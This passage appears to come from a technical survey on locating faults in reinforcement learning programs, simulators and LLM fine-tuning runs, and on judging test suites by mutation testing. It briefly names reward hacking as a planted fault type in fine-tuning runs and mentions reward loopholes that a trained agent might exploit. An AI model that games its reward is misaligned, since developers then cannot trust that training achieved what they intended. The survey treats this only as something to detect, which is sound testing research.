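Most of the evidence comes from small tasks. Lin and colleagues list the environments that at least three papers have used, with counts from the review of 49 studies by Sunba and colleagues:

| Environment | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 12 |
| Mountain Car | 8 |
| Lunar Lander | 7 |
| BipedalWalker, CARLA | 4 each |
| Frozen Lake, Super Mario, the landmark game, Taxi | 3 each |

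All nine are simulations, and only CARLA is meant to reproduce a real job in much detail. The starting configurations of the three most popular tasks consist of two to four numbers, at least in the versions that Lin and colleagues used. With so few numbers, a tester may not need a clever search. Mazouni and colleagues ran their Lunar Lander agent from four million evenly spaced starts and mapped where it failed.

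Nobody can do that with a driving simulator. In the replication of MDPFuzz, a starting state in CARLA consists of 406 numbers, and each test takes seconds to minutes. Efficient search matters most for tasks like this, but experiments on them are also the hardest to repeat. Mazouni and colleagues ran each method five times on the six other tasks but only three times on CARLA.

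## How are faults in a reinforcement learning program or simulator located?

Knowing which episodes an agent fails doesn't tell the developer what to repair. Often there is no competent agent to test, because the return stays low throughout training. In one case from Stack Overflow, a developer's Cart Pole agent got stuck at a return well below the best possible. The program used DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that trains a network to estimate the value Q(s, a) of each action. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate, so it hardly ever tried the alternatives and couldn't detect that its estimates were wrong.

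Many other faults produce the same flat learning curve. The code that updates the network could be wrong, the reward could have the wrong sign, the observations could leave out the pole's speed, or the simulator could have the wrong gravity. The task could also just be hard. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) lists 11 faulty programs with their symptoms. In seven of them, bad performance was the only symptom, yet those seven had five different types of fault. The tools for supervised programs check the network and its training settings, so they would miss most of these causes.

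Even the shape of the curve can lead a developer who stops training early to look for a bug in the wrong run. In *FARL*, Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on DoorKey, a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and leave. With one design, agents got out in 79.9 per cent of episodes after 75,000 steps, but in only 5.2 per cent by 300,000. Another design started at 8.0 per cent and reached 99.5 per cent at 150,000 steps.

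### Eleven types of fault

Nikanjam and colleagues made the first taxonomy of faults specific to reinforcement learning programs. They read 329 Stack Overflow questions with accepted answers and 432 closed GitHub issues from four frameworks. They discarded general programming errors, bugs in the frameworks themselves and cases with no clear cause, then sorted the remaining 27 faults into 11 types. They then asked 19 developers and researchers which types they had encountered.

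Several types of fault involve the target network, a slightly older copy of the main network. DQN uses this copy to calculate what the main network should learn, and updates it periodically.

| Type | What goes wrong in the code | Had met it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The program doesn't advance the environment and collect the reward at the right time | 37 |
| Missing terminal state | It overlooks the end of an episode | 58 |
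| Missing reset or close | The reset call is in the wrong place, so an episode starts from leftovers of the last one | 63 |
| Missing exploration | The agent never takes a random action | 89 |
| Poor exploration rate | Random actions are too common, too rare or fade at the wrong speed | 89 |
| Wrong update rule | The formula for learning from new experience is wrong | 89 |
| Poor update frequency | The program refreshes the target network too often or too rarely | 84 |
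| Wrong network update | It updates the wrong network, or the update statement is missing | 84 |
| Wrong gradients | It computes one network's gradients with respect to another network | 68 |
| Wrong output layer | The outputs don't match the actions or values that the algorithm needs | 47 |
| Wrong output activation | A sigmoid, for example, confines value estimates to between 0 and 1 | 58 |

Missing exploration was the type that most respondents (63 per cent) called both serious and hard to fix, although the repair can be small. The accepted answer to the Cart Pole question added two lines that make the agent act at random with probability 2^(−episode/30). Every action is random in episode 0, half are in episode 30 and a quarter are in episode 60. By episode 300, about one action in a thousand is random, which may be too few if the agent still has something to learn.

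The 11 types are based on only 27 faults, and only 9 per cent of the people invited to the survey answered. None of the types concerns the reward. Three respondents mentioned the definition of the task, including the reward function, but Nikanjam and colleagues did not regard this as a fault in the program. Faults that nobody could explain are probably underrepresented too, because the researchers used only questions with an accepted answer. Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023), in *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, found that 70 per cent of Stack Overflow questions about deep reinforcement learning had no accepted answer, although some of these had a correct answer that the person asking never marked as accepted.

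### How a missed ending corrupts the values

A missing terminal state does its damage through the learning target. For each step in its records, DQN calculates the value that the network should have given:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), if the episode continues in state s′

target = r, if s′ ends the episode

In Cart Pole, the agent earns one point for every step, including the one on which the pole falls. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1 for that last step, 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 for the step before it, and 9.56 for a step with ten points still to come. The agent learns from these differences to keep the pole from falling.

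Now suppose the program skips the check for the end of the episode. It then adds 0.99 times the network's estimate for the fallen pole. The agent never acts from that state, so no target corrects the estimate, and the network will tend to give the fallen pole the value of similar states. If it gives the fallen pole the same value V as the state just before the fall, V goes from 0 to 1, then to 1.99, and after 100 rounds to 63.4. It settles at 100, where V = 1 + 0.99V. Balancing the pole for ever is also worth 100, so the network's estimates no longer rank balancing above falling.

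The opposite mistake is to treat a time limit as a real ending. If an episode stops after 500 steps with the pole upright, the target for that last step should be about 1 + 0.99 · 100 = 100. A program that marks the state as final sets the target to 1, so the agent learns to assign almost no value to a well-balanced pole.

### Checking the program's structure

Nikanjam and colleagues also built DRLinter, which checks a graph of the program against rules without running the program, much as NeuraLint does for supervised programs. The nodes stand for parts of the program, such as starting the environment, taking a step, exploring and updating each network. DRLinter uses each rule to check for a missing node, a missing connection or a wrong value. For example, it reports a missing step if the program starts the environment but doesn't then take a step.

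Researchers planted a fault in each of 15 programs, and DRLinter found all of them. On six real faulty programs, it found 75 per cent of the faults and raised no false alarms. It missed an unsuitable activation function, for example, because the graph it checks leaves out the details of the networks. A check takes less than two seconds.

These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. The researchers took the six real programs from their own collection, so they already knew the faults when they built the tool. Every test program was faulty, so the tests don't show how often DRLinter would flag a correct one. DRLinter handles only DQN programs written with two particular libraries, and it can't detect faults that appear only when the program runs.

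### What a later taxonomy kept

Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, built a larger taxonomy as a basis for planting realistic faults. They started from 2,787 posts and other items and ended with 48 types of fault in eight groups. Six of the 11 older types survive: missing reset or close, missing exploration, poor exploration rate (under a new name), wrong update rule, poor update frequency and wrong network update. They dropped each of the other five for at least one of these reasons:

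- The fault affects only people who write the learning algorithm themselves.
- It can occur in any deep learning program.
- The posts they collected contained no evidence of it, only a how-to question for example.
- It is a general coding error.
- The post contained no code for the agent.

The main difference between the two taxonomies is that Nikanjam and colleagues looked largely at people who write an algorithm from scratch, while Thomas and colleagues looked at people who apply a ready-made one to their own problem. Someone who uses a library doesn't normally write the gradient calculation, but does have to write a reward. The newer taxonomy therefore has a group for reward functions, with faults such as a reward that comes too rarely or doesn't cover everything the agent might do. It also covers observations that omit something the agent needs. Both taxonomies include mistakes with endings,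 which the newer one lists as wrongly set termination flags and a missing check for the end of the episode. Both lists are relevant to a developer who writes the algorithm and the environment.

Researchers found it hard to name the cause even when they had an accepted answer to read. Pairs of researchers reached an agreement score of only 0.546 before discussing their labels, and 0.926 afterwards. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and data below about 0.67 are usually considered unreliable.

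### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can narrow down the causes by running the quickest tests first. These use environments small enough to solve by hand, so the program learns them in seconds or minutes and the developer knows the right answer.

| Tiny environment | Right answer | A wrong answer points to |
|---|---|---|
| One step, one action, reward always 1 | A value of 1 | The loss or the weight update |
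| One step, an observation of −1 or 1, and a reward equal to it | A value equal to the observation | The path from observation to network |
| Two steps, a reward of 1 at the end, γ = 0.5 | Values of 0.5, then 1 | Discounting or the handling of endings |
| One step, two actions, only one of which pays | The agent picks the one that pays | Exploration or the choice of action |

The size of the error can identify the bug. Suppose a program ignores the end of the two-step episode and treats the first observation of the next episode as its continuation. Then V₂ = 1 + 0.5V₁ and V₁ = 0.5V₂, so the program learns V₁ = 0.67 and V₂ = 1.33 instead of 0.5 and 1. Passing all four tests rules out gross errors in the learning code, but not poorly chosen settings that matter only on larger tasks, such as how often to refresh the target network.

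The observations and reward of the real task can be checked next, without any training. For the parking agent, the developer can script one drive that parks neatly and another that hits a car, and print every observation and reward. If the collision earns more reward, the reward is wrong. If the car turns but the heading in the observation stays the same, the observation is wrong. The developer can also look for two situations that need different actions but produce the same observation. Without speeds, for example, a Cart Pole agent can't distinguish an upright pole that is falling left from one that is falling right. These checks rule out swapped, frozen and missing inputs and obvious errors in the reward, but not a loophole in the reward that only a trained agent would find.

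If both sets of checks pass, the developer brings in a trusted implementation of the algorithm and a standard task that it is known to solve:

| Own program on the standard task | Trusted program on the own task | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Learns | The own program's code or settings |
| Learns | Fails | The environment, observations or reward, or a hard task |
| Learns | Learns | Settings that don't suit the own task |
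| Fails | Fails | Possibly two separate problems |

The second row doesn't prove that the environment is at fault. In a DoorKey experiment, Jin and colleagues kept the observations, reward and exploration fixed and changed only the learning algorithm and its settings. The success rate after 300,000 steps rose from 20 to 100 per cent. It also helps to confirm that each run used the intended code and settings, as their system does before interpreting a result. Trusted implementations can differ in details such as the episode limit, so the developer has to match those first.

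Testing with several random seeds comes last because it takes the most computing time, although a surprising result in the comparison is worth repeating once or twice before then. If the agent learns the task with most seeds but fails with a few, the program can evidently solve the task, and the problem is instability or bad luck. If the agent fails with every seed, bad luck is unlikely to be the cause.

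The remaining possibility is that the task is hard, which no test can establish by elimination. In Adroit Hand Relocate, a simulated hand has to pick up an object and carry it to a target. A standard algorithm with the task's own reward and observations succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts after 5 million training steps. FARL, in which a language model repeatedly redesigns the observations, reward, algorithm and settings, produced a design that succeeded in 97.1 per cent after the same amount of training. The search for that design used about 408 million steps, so showing that a task is not too hard can take far more computation than finding a bug.

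### Wrong physics in the simulator

Neither taxonomy has a category for a simulator with the wrong physics. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, look for such faults using invariants, which are equations that a correct simulator must always satisfy. Reacher, for instance, is a simulated arm with two links of lengths ℓ₁ = 0.10 and ℓ₂ = 0.11. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of its joints, its fingertip must be at

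x = ℓ₁ cos θ₁ + ℓ₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = ℓ₁ sin θ₁ + ℓ₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

Other invariants are quantities that must stay constant, such as the energy of a frictionless pendulum with no motor running.

One method first measures how badly each equation fails on data from the suspect simulator, compared with data from a correct one, to find which equation the suspect simulator violates. For example, if someone typed 0.13 instead of 0.11 for the length of a simulated arm's second link, the fingertip would be at 0.23 with the arm straight, while the equation predicts 0.21.

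That measurement could result from a second link of 0.13 or a first link of 0.12, since either would put the fingertip at 0.23. With the elbow bent at a right angle, the fingertip is at (0.10, 0.13), whereas a first link of 0.12 would put it at (0.12, 0.11). Only the longer second link fits both poses. The method does the equivalent with thousands of poses. It works out which equation the faulty simulator obeys, then changes one constant at a time in the correct equation to see which change reproduces the faulty one. It measures lengths in units of the first link, so it reported the second link's length as 1.3000. The specified value is 1.1.

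Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in Reacher and in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. With noise-free data, the method identified the broken equations in all 15 cases. Seven of the faults were single wrong constants, and the method identified each constant and estimated its value with an error of at most about two parts in ten million. For seven others, such as a term missing from the equations of motion, it correctly reported that no single constant could explain the data.

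The method's advantage is that it identifies the broken law. A simple step-by-step comparison of two simulators started from identical states also detected all 15 faults, but it couldn't locate them. This advantage comes mostly from the list of correct equations, since an ordinary statistical test that used the same equations located 14 of the 15. The method therefore requires someone to know the correct physics beforehand.

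Even slight noise in the observations makes the method much worse at identifying constants. It identified up to six of the seven with random errors of 10⁻⁷, at most four at 10⁻⁶, and only two at 10⁻⁵. Those two are the arm lengths, which a single pose can reveal. The other five depend on small changes in energy over time, which the noise hides. Finding the broken equation is more robust to noise and still worked for 12 of the 15 faults at 10⁻³. The method as a whole suits simulators better than recordings from real robots.

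Large time steps can also hide faults. The standard version of Acrobot advances 0.2 seconds at a time, which approximates the motion so roughly that its energy drifts, and the method missed even a 30 per cent error in a link's mass. With steps of 0.05 seconds, it located errors of 0.1 per cent. The method found no usable equations for two walking and running robots, whose feet keep hitting the ground.

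Training is a poor way to catch faults such as incorrect constants, because agents can learn despite them. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave Acrobot agents a bonus calculated from the pendulum's energy. The agents learned about as fast when the mass used in that calculation was wrong by 100 per cent as when it was correct.

The researchers also compared 350 pairs of releases of 11 standard environments and found no changes in the physics. However, Reacher reads the joint angles at the end of a time step but the fingertip's position from slightly earlier. The mismatch is about six billionths, too small to affect any agent. In another environment, a double pendulum on a cart, the releases differed only by rounding on the first step. The difference then grew tenfold every 32 steps because the system is chaotic, which made the releases seem very different. A developer who compares a simulator with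 a trusted version should start both from the same state and compare the first step.

### Faults in the fine-tuning of language models

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains an existing language model further with rewards. Its "environment" may be just a program that checks answers, but generating text, scoring it and updating the weights can each go wrong. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, planted 16 types of fault in training runs on an arithmetic task:

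| Family | Types |
|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated rewards, rewards near zero, reward hacking |
| Generated text | Empty, repetitive, too short or too long |
| Weight updates | Updates that are too aggressive, updates that almost stop, a rapid loss of variety |
| Credit assignment (which action earned the reward) | Wrong value estimates, unstable estimates of how good an action was, delayed rewards credited to the wrong step |
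| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls, corrupted observations, episodes that end wrongly |

The RFT-FM system monitors signals that training already produces, including the reward, answer length, entropy (how varied the model's choices are) and KL divergence (how far the model has moved from a reference model). It learns from healthy runs how these signals normally change, and raises an alarm when a run deviates. A second component compares the pattern of deviations with those of known faults. For example, empty answers lower both reward and length, while overly aggressive updates mainly raise the KL divergence.

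RFT-FM detected 79 per cent of the obvious faults and 59 per cent of the subtle ones. Its F1 score for identifying the type of fault, which accounts for both missed faults and wrong labels, was 85.5 per cent on obvious faults and 42.2 per cent on subtle ones. Even the lower score is far better than guessing among 16 types. Credit-assignment faults were the hardest to detect, and RFT-FM missed about half of even the obvious ones.

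Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores of 88 and 74 per cent for detection, but these are hard to interpret because only 11 of the 779 runs were healthy. A detector that always raised an alarm would score about 98 per cent on the obvious faults. The published precision implies roughly one false alarm in the 11 healthy runs, which are too few to estimate the false alarm rate accurately. The researchers also kept only faulty runs whose signals showed the expected pattern, which makes detection easier than it would be in practice.

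Naming the type of fault doesn't always locate its cause. "Rewards near zero" describes a symptom, and the developer still has to find out whether the checker is broken or the answers are bad. This may be partly why automatic repair worked poorly. When a language model adjusted the settings of faulty runs, 46 per cent of the runs improved, but the median run was about 6 per cent further from normal than before.

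The 16 types leave out a fault that comes from using two programs to run one model. Developers often generate text with software built for speed and update the weights with different software. Rounding and other details can make the two programs assign different probabilities to the same text, although the update formula may be based on their being equal. Small differences add up if they are in the same direction. If one program gives every token a probability 0.1 per cent higher, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is 2.7 times as high. To check for this, a developer can load the same weights into both programs, give them the same text and compare the probabilities token by token. If the two agree before the first update and diverge sharply after it, the generating program is probably still using the old weights.

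## Can planted faults show how good a test suite is?

Researchers trained or evaluated many of the fault-finding tools above on planted faults, because real faults are scarce and hard to reproduce. Mutation testing instead plants faults to measure how good a test suite is. A suite that misses most of the planted faults probably misses many accidental ones too.

In ordinary software, a tool copies a working program many times and changes one small thing in each copy, such as a plus sign to a minus. The copies are called mutants, and the rules for making them are mutation operators. The tester takes the tests that the original program passes and runs them on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if its result differs from the original's, and

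mutation score = mutants killed / mutants made

Suppose a payroll program taxes incomes above 1,000, and a mutant taxes incomes of 1,000 or more. Tests with incomes of 500 and 2,000 give the same results for both programs. Only an income of exactly 1,000 kills the mutant, so if the mutant survives, the tester knows which test to add.

Equivalent and trivial mutants distort the score. An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. For example, a loop that counts up from 0 by 1 stops at the same point whether its condition is "less than 10" or "not equal to 10". A trivial mutant fails almost every test, so even a poor suite kills it.

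### Changing the weights or the training program

In *DeepMutation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed 16 mutation operators for neural networks. Eight change the training data or program, for instance by mislabelling images or removing a layer, so the tester has to retrain the network. The other eight change a network that is already trained, for instance by adding noise to its weights or swapping two neurons, and need no retraining.

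With thousands of test images, almost every mutant gets at least one wrong, so the ordinary score would be close to 1 for any suite. Ma and colleagues therefore count classes:

score = Σₘ (number of classes in which the suite kills mutant m) / (number of mutants · number of classes)

With two mutants and ten digits, a suite that catches one mutant on four digits and the other on seven scores 11/20 = 0.55.

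They compared test suites spread evenly over all classes with suites that drew about 80 per cent of their images from one class. The even suites scored higher every time. The score counts classes, so it favours even suites by design, but these suites also had a higher average error rate on the mutants, a measure that doesn't count classes.

The operators in *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) are meant to imitate human mistakes, unlike those of Ma and colleagues. Humbatova and colleagues derived 35 operators from three studies of real faults and built 24 of them into a tool. All 24 act before training, for example by lowering the learning rate or changing the loss function. They left out faults that crash the program, since any test would reveal those.

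Retraining makes this approach slow. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on one small digit classifier in which DeepCrime took more than 123 hours, while DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters trained networks, took less than 49 minutes.

### Why one retrained mutant proves nothing

A retrained network differs from the original even if nobody planted a fault in it. Ma and colleagues' classifier of colour photographs got 78.3 per cent of its test images right. In an evenly spread sample of the images it got right, the retrained mutants got an average of 17.2 per cent wrong. Retraining alone could explain much of that 17.2 per cent, because a correct copy trained with another seed would also miss some of these images. If two correct copies each had an accuracy of 78.3 per cent and made independent errors, the second would miss 21.7 per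 cent of the images that the first got right. Real networks tend to misclassify the same images, so the true figure is lower than 21.7 per cent.

Jahangirova and Tonella (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, therefore proposed a statistical definition of killing. The tester trains several correct copies and several faulty ones, measures the accuracy of each on the test suite, and checks whether the two groups differ by more than chance would explain. DeepCrime trains 20 of each and requires two things:

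- a p-value below 0.05;
- an effect size of at least 0.5. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

The following accuracies are invented. A tester trains five correct and five faulty digit classifiers and runs two test suites on all ten.

| Suite and program | Accuracy of the five copies (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
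| Easy suite, correct | 97.1, 96.6, 97.4, 96.9, 97.0 | 97.0 |
| Easy suite, faulty | 96.8, 97.2, 96.5, 97.0, 96.5 | 96.8 |
| Hard suite, correct | 91.0, 90.4, 91.5, 90.7, 91.4 | 91.0 |
| Hard suite, faulty | 89.6, 90.3, 89.1, 90.5, 90.5 | 90.0 |

On the easy suite, d is 0.2/0.3 = 0.67, which is large enough, but a t-test gives p = 0.32, so the suite does not kill the mutant. On the hard suite, d is 1.0/0.55 = 1.8 and p is 0.02, so the suite kills it. A tester who trained only one copy of each might have compared the second correct copy (90.4) with the fourth faulty one (90.5) and concluded that the fault was harmless. The minimum effect size matters when there are many copies, because with thousands of them even a drop of 0.01 points could be statistically significant.

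The verdict can still depend on which copies the tester trained. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) reports that Florian Tambon and colleagues showed this for DeepCrime's rule and reduced the problem with a Bayesian method. Instead of a single yes or no, a probabilistic method can report how likely the suite is to kill the mutant and how uncertain that estimate is. As a simplified example, suppose a tester repeats the comparison with 20 independent sets of copies, and the suite kills the mutant in 14 of them. A tester who ran only one comparison could easily have found that the suite missed the mutant. If every killing probability was equally plausible beforehand, the estimate after all 20 comparisons is 15/22, or 0.68, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.48 to 0.85.

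### Which mutants count towards the score?

An operator's usefulness depends on its settings. One that deletes training images may change nothing if it removes only a handful, and it ruins any network if it removes nearly all of them. Jahangirova and Tonella found that 17 of 20 existing operators could be useful, but only with carefully chosen settings.

DeepCrime handles this by using the training data as a reference. It treats a mutant as killable if the training data kill it. It treats a mutant as trivial if, on average, at least 90 per cent of the training inputs get a right answer from the correct copy and a wrong one from the matching faulty copy. The mutation score for an operator is the share of the killable settings that the test suite also kills. In an example from Humbatova and colleagues, the operator deletes training data. If the training data kill every mutant with more than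 5 per cent deleted, up to a maximum of 99 per cent, and the test suite kills only those with more than 25 per cent deleted, the score is (99 − 25)/(99 − 5) = 0.79.

The training data are a poor basis for judging mutants when a network has memorised them. A fault may make the network worse on new images, but if the original and the mutant both still score nearly 100 per cent on the training images, DeepCrime discards the mutant as probably equivalent. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* describes two cases in which saturated accuracies led DeepCrime to discard many candidate mutants.

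### Planting faults in an agent's training

An agent's training gives the operators more places to act:

| Target | Examples of planted faults |
|---|---|
| Reward | Add noise, make rewards rarer, change their scale |
| Discounting | Change γ or leave it out |
| Exploration | Change the minimum share of random actions |
| Stored experience | Pair an action with the wrong next state and reward, change how many past steps the program keeps |
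| Training | Stop early, start learning late, refresh the target network too often or too rarely |

Tambon and colleagues built a tool called RLMutation with 11 operators. They used three learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and trained 20 agents for each combination of algorithm, environment and fault. One operator had two versions and some did not apply to DQN, which left 68 cases. They tried three rules for killing a mutant in the original environment:

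- Pair each faulty agent with a correct one. The mutant is dead if the faulty agent earns less than 90 per cent of the correct agent's return in at least 80 per cent of pairs. This killed 44 of the 68.
- Compare the returns of the two groups with DeepCrime's statistical test. This killed 49.
- Compare distributions of returns. Measure how far apart two samples of correct agents are, then how far a sample of faulty agents is from a sample of correct ones, and test whether the second distance is larger. This killed 57.

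The choice of rule therefore affects whether many mutants count as killed. But the rule with the most kills isn't necessarily the best, because an oversensitive rule would also "kill" correct agents. The distance rule has this risk because it repeatedly draws samples of ten from the same 20 agents. The draws aren't independent, so adding more can make a small difference look significant without adding evidence. Using the rule to compare two separate groups of correct agents would show how often it gives a false positive.

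Tambon and colleagues then made further test environments by changing the masses of the cart and pole in Cart Pole, and the gravity and side-engine power in Lunar Lander. They searched for the most extreme values at which correct agents still earned about their usual return. These environments revealed faults that the original had missed. With PPO on Cart Pole and the statistical test on returns, noise in the reward went unnoticed in the original environment, but three of the four test environments exposed it. Other faults were trivial to detect. With the same statistical test, every environment exposed six of the planted faults, including the wrong loss function and a failure to update the agent's observations.

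### Do harder suites for agents score higher?

Thomas and colleagues proposed 15 operators based on their taxonomy of real faults and implemented eight in their tool, μPRL. They left operators such as making rewards rarer for later because these need custom code for each environment. They tested four algorithms (DQN, PPO, SAC and TQC) on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, the parking task and the humanoid, with two algorithms per environment. They trained ten correct agents for each pair of algorithm and environment and ten faulty agents for each setting of an operator, about 1,700 faulty agents in all.

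The tester pairs each correct agent with a faulty one that starts from the same seed, counts each agent's failures on the test configurations, and applies Fisher's exact test. The test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both agents are equally reliable. If the correct agent fails 2 of 50 tests and the faulty one fails 10, p is 0.03 and the pair counts as a kill. If the faulty one fails only 7, p is 0.16 and the pair is not a kill. The tester then leaves out every pair in which the correct agent did worse, and the suite kills the mutant if at least half the remaining pairs are kills.

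Leaving out those pairs is a mistake if agents vary a lot. If a tester compares a correct program with itself, the first agent might be clearly better in four out of ten pairs, clearly worse in four and about equal in two. The rule would discard the four pairs in which the first agent is worse and count four kills among the other six, so it would "kill" a program with no fault. Thomas and colleagues repeated their analysis with the bootstrap and got the same verdict for 88 per cent of the faulty agents, but agreement between two methods doesn't show how often either raises a false alarm.

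To see whether the score distinguishes good suites from bad ones, they built an easy suite and a hard one for each task. The easy suite contained the 50 of 200 random configurations that the correct agent handled most easily. For the hard suite, they trained failure predictors on each mutant's training configurations and used these predictors to choose 100 configurations.

| Task and algorithm | Average score, easy suite | Average score, hard suite |
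|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Cart Pole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The hard suite has the higher average in all eight rows, often by a wide margin. It did no better than the easy suite on RLMutation's mutants. On Cart Pole, both suites killed 90 per cent of them with DQN and 92 per cent with PPO. On Lunar Lander, both killed about 83 per cent with PPO, but with DQN the easy suite killed all of them and the hard suite only 82 per cent. μPRL's mutants are evidently less trivial than RLMutation's.

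However, the comparison favours the hard suite. That suite is twice as large, which by itself makes a significant result more likely. Failure rates of 4 and 14 per cent give p = 0.16 with 50 tests per agent but p = 0.02 with 100. The predictors also learned from the same mutants that the suite then had to kill, which partly accounts for a high score. The experiment shows that the score can distinguish two very different suites, but not that it can rank two ordinary ones or that a suite with a higher score finds more real faults.

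Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *DRLMutation*, created 107 mutation operators by systematically combining the parts of a reinforcement learning system that can go wrong with ways of changing them, a broader approach than starting from reported faults. They tested the operators on Cart Pole, Lunar Lander, a version of Mountain Car with continuous actions, the Atari game Breakout and the CARLA driving simulator. Most of the operators could impair the agent's decisions without disturbing training. Such mutants are useful for judging a test suite because a developer who only watched the training curve would miss the fault.

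### Supervised models and agents compared

Altering trained weights takes little computation, but the resulting mutants can be unstable. *MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing tools of this kind often produce mutants that behave differently when the tester retrains the original network or applies the same operator again. The paper introduces a tool that adds a stability check. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* reports that this tool makes mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime but is slightly less sensitive to the quality of the test suite.

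| | Supervised models | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 20 copies per mutant with DeepCrime; no retraining if the tool alters weights | 20 agents per mutant with RLMutation, 10 with μPRL, plus an episode for every test |
| Stability | The verdict can depend on which copies the tester trained | Three killing rules gave 44, 49 and 57 kills out of 68 |
| Telling suites apart | DeepCrime does this much better than DeepMutation++ | μPRL's average score was higher for the hard suite in all eight cases; RLMutation's was about equal in three cases and lower for the hard suite in one |

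These experiments used different tasks, rules and test suites, so they can't show how much worse the problems are for agents. For supervised models, DeepCrime's mutants, which are modelled on reported faults, distinguished test suites better than DeepMutation++'s altered networks. The agent experiments can't show whether using such mutants helps, because RLMutation and μPRL both use them.

### Do planted faults behave like real ones?

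Mutation testing relies on the coupling effect, the idea that tests that catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. The evidence for this is good in ordinary software. Just and colleagues found in 2014 that mutation scores correlate with the detection of real faults in several Java projects, and Petrović and colleagues confirmed the link at Google in 2021.

The theory also assumes that programmers write nearly correct code, so that a small change resembles a mistake they might make. Programmers don't write a network's weights, so swapping two neurons doesn't resemble any such mistake. For similar reasons, Panichella and Liem (2021) questioned whether the classical assumptions apply to machine learning in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*

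*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* tested this on 86 real faults from four public collections. The researchers trained each faulty program, its corrected version and DeepCrime's mutants of the corrected version five times, and also made mutants with DeepMutation++. For every test input t, they calculated how often the mutant got it wrong when the correct model got it right, p_M(t), and the same for the real fault, p_F(t). Two measures compare them:

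coupling = Σ min(p_M, p_F) / Σ p_M

similarity = Σ min(p_M, p_F) / Σ max(p_M, p_F)

For example, on three images the mutant might have probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the real fault 0.6, 0 and 0.6. The coupling is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, so half of what reveals the mutant also reveals the fault. The similarity is lower, 0.6/1.8 = 0.33, because it also counts the third image, which reveals only the real fault.

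DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. The researchers counted ties as wins for DeepCrime, which inflates those counts, but the differences in scores were also significant (p < 0.001). Still, the typical similarity for DeepCrime's operators was only about 0.15 to 0.25, so even the more realistic mutants and the real faults caused failures on largely different inputs.

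Some of DeepCrime's advantage may come from retraining rather than from realistic faults. Any retrained network gets some borderline images wrong that the original got right, so a retrained mutant and a retrained faulty program will share some failures even if their faults are unrelated. Mutants made by altering the weights without retraining don't have this source of shared failures. Comparing the real faults with copies retrained without any fault would show how large the effect is.

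A later experiment by the same researchers adds to this doubt. TensorMutation uses a neural network that has learned how DeepCrime's faults change a model's weights, and applies similar changes without retraining. On 12 real faults, the median similarity was 0.181 for TensorMutation, 0.130 for DeepCrime, 0.117 for random weight changes of the same size as TensorMutation's, and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. Only TensorMutation's lead over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. The random changes did almost as well as DeepCrime, so DeepMutation++ may do badly partly because its changes are the wrong size. But the experiment covered only 12 faults, and every method scored zero on two of them because their test sets were so poor.

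Real faults also tend to occur together. Jahangirova and colleagues note that DeepCrime plants one fault at a time, while a faulty program in a benchmark may have both the wrong activation function and the wrong loss function. Combined faults can be harder to detect. Tambon and colleagues planted pairs of faults in agents. For 6 of the 12 pairs, the statistical test on returns detected the pair in fewer test environments than it detected at least one of the two faults planted alone.

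The real faults in these comparisons are an imperfect standard, because most of the benchmark faults that Jahangirova and colleagues checked failed at least one test of realism. Both comparisons also used only classifiers. For reinforcement learning agents, Thomas and colleagues based μPRL's mutation operators on faults that developers had reported, but did not check whether the mutants fail in the same configurations as agents with those faults.
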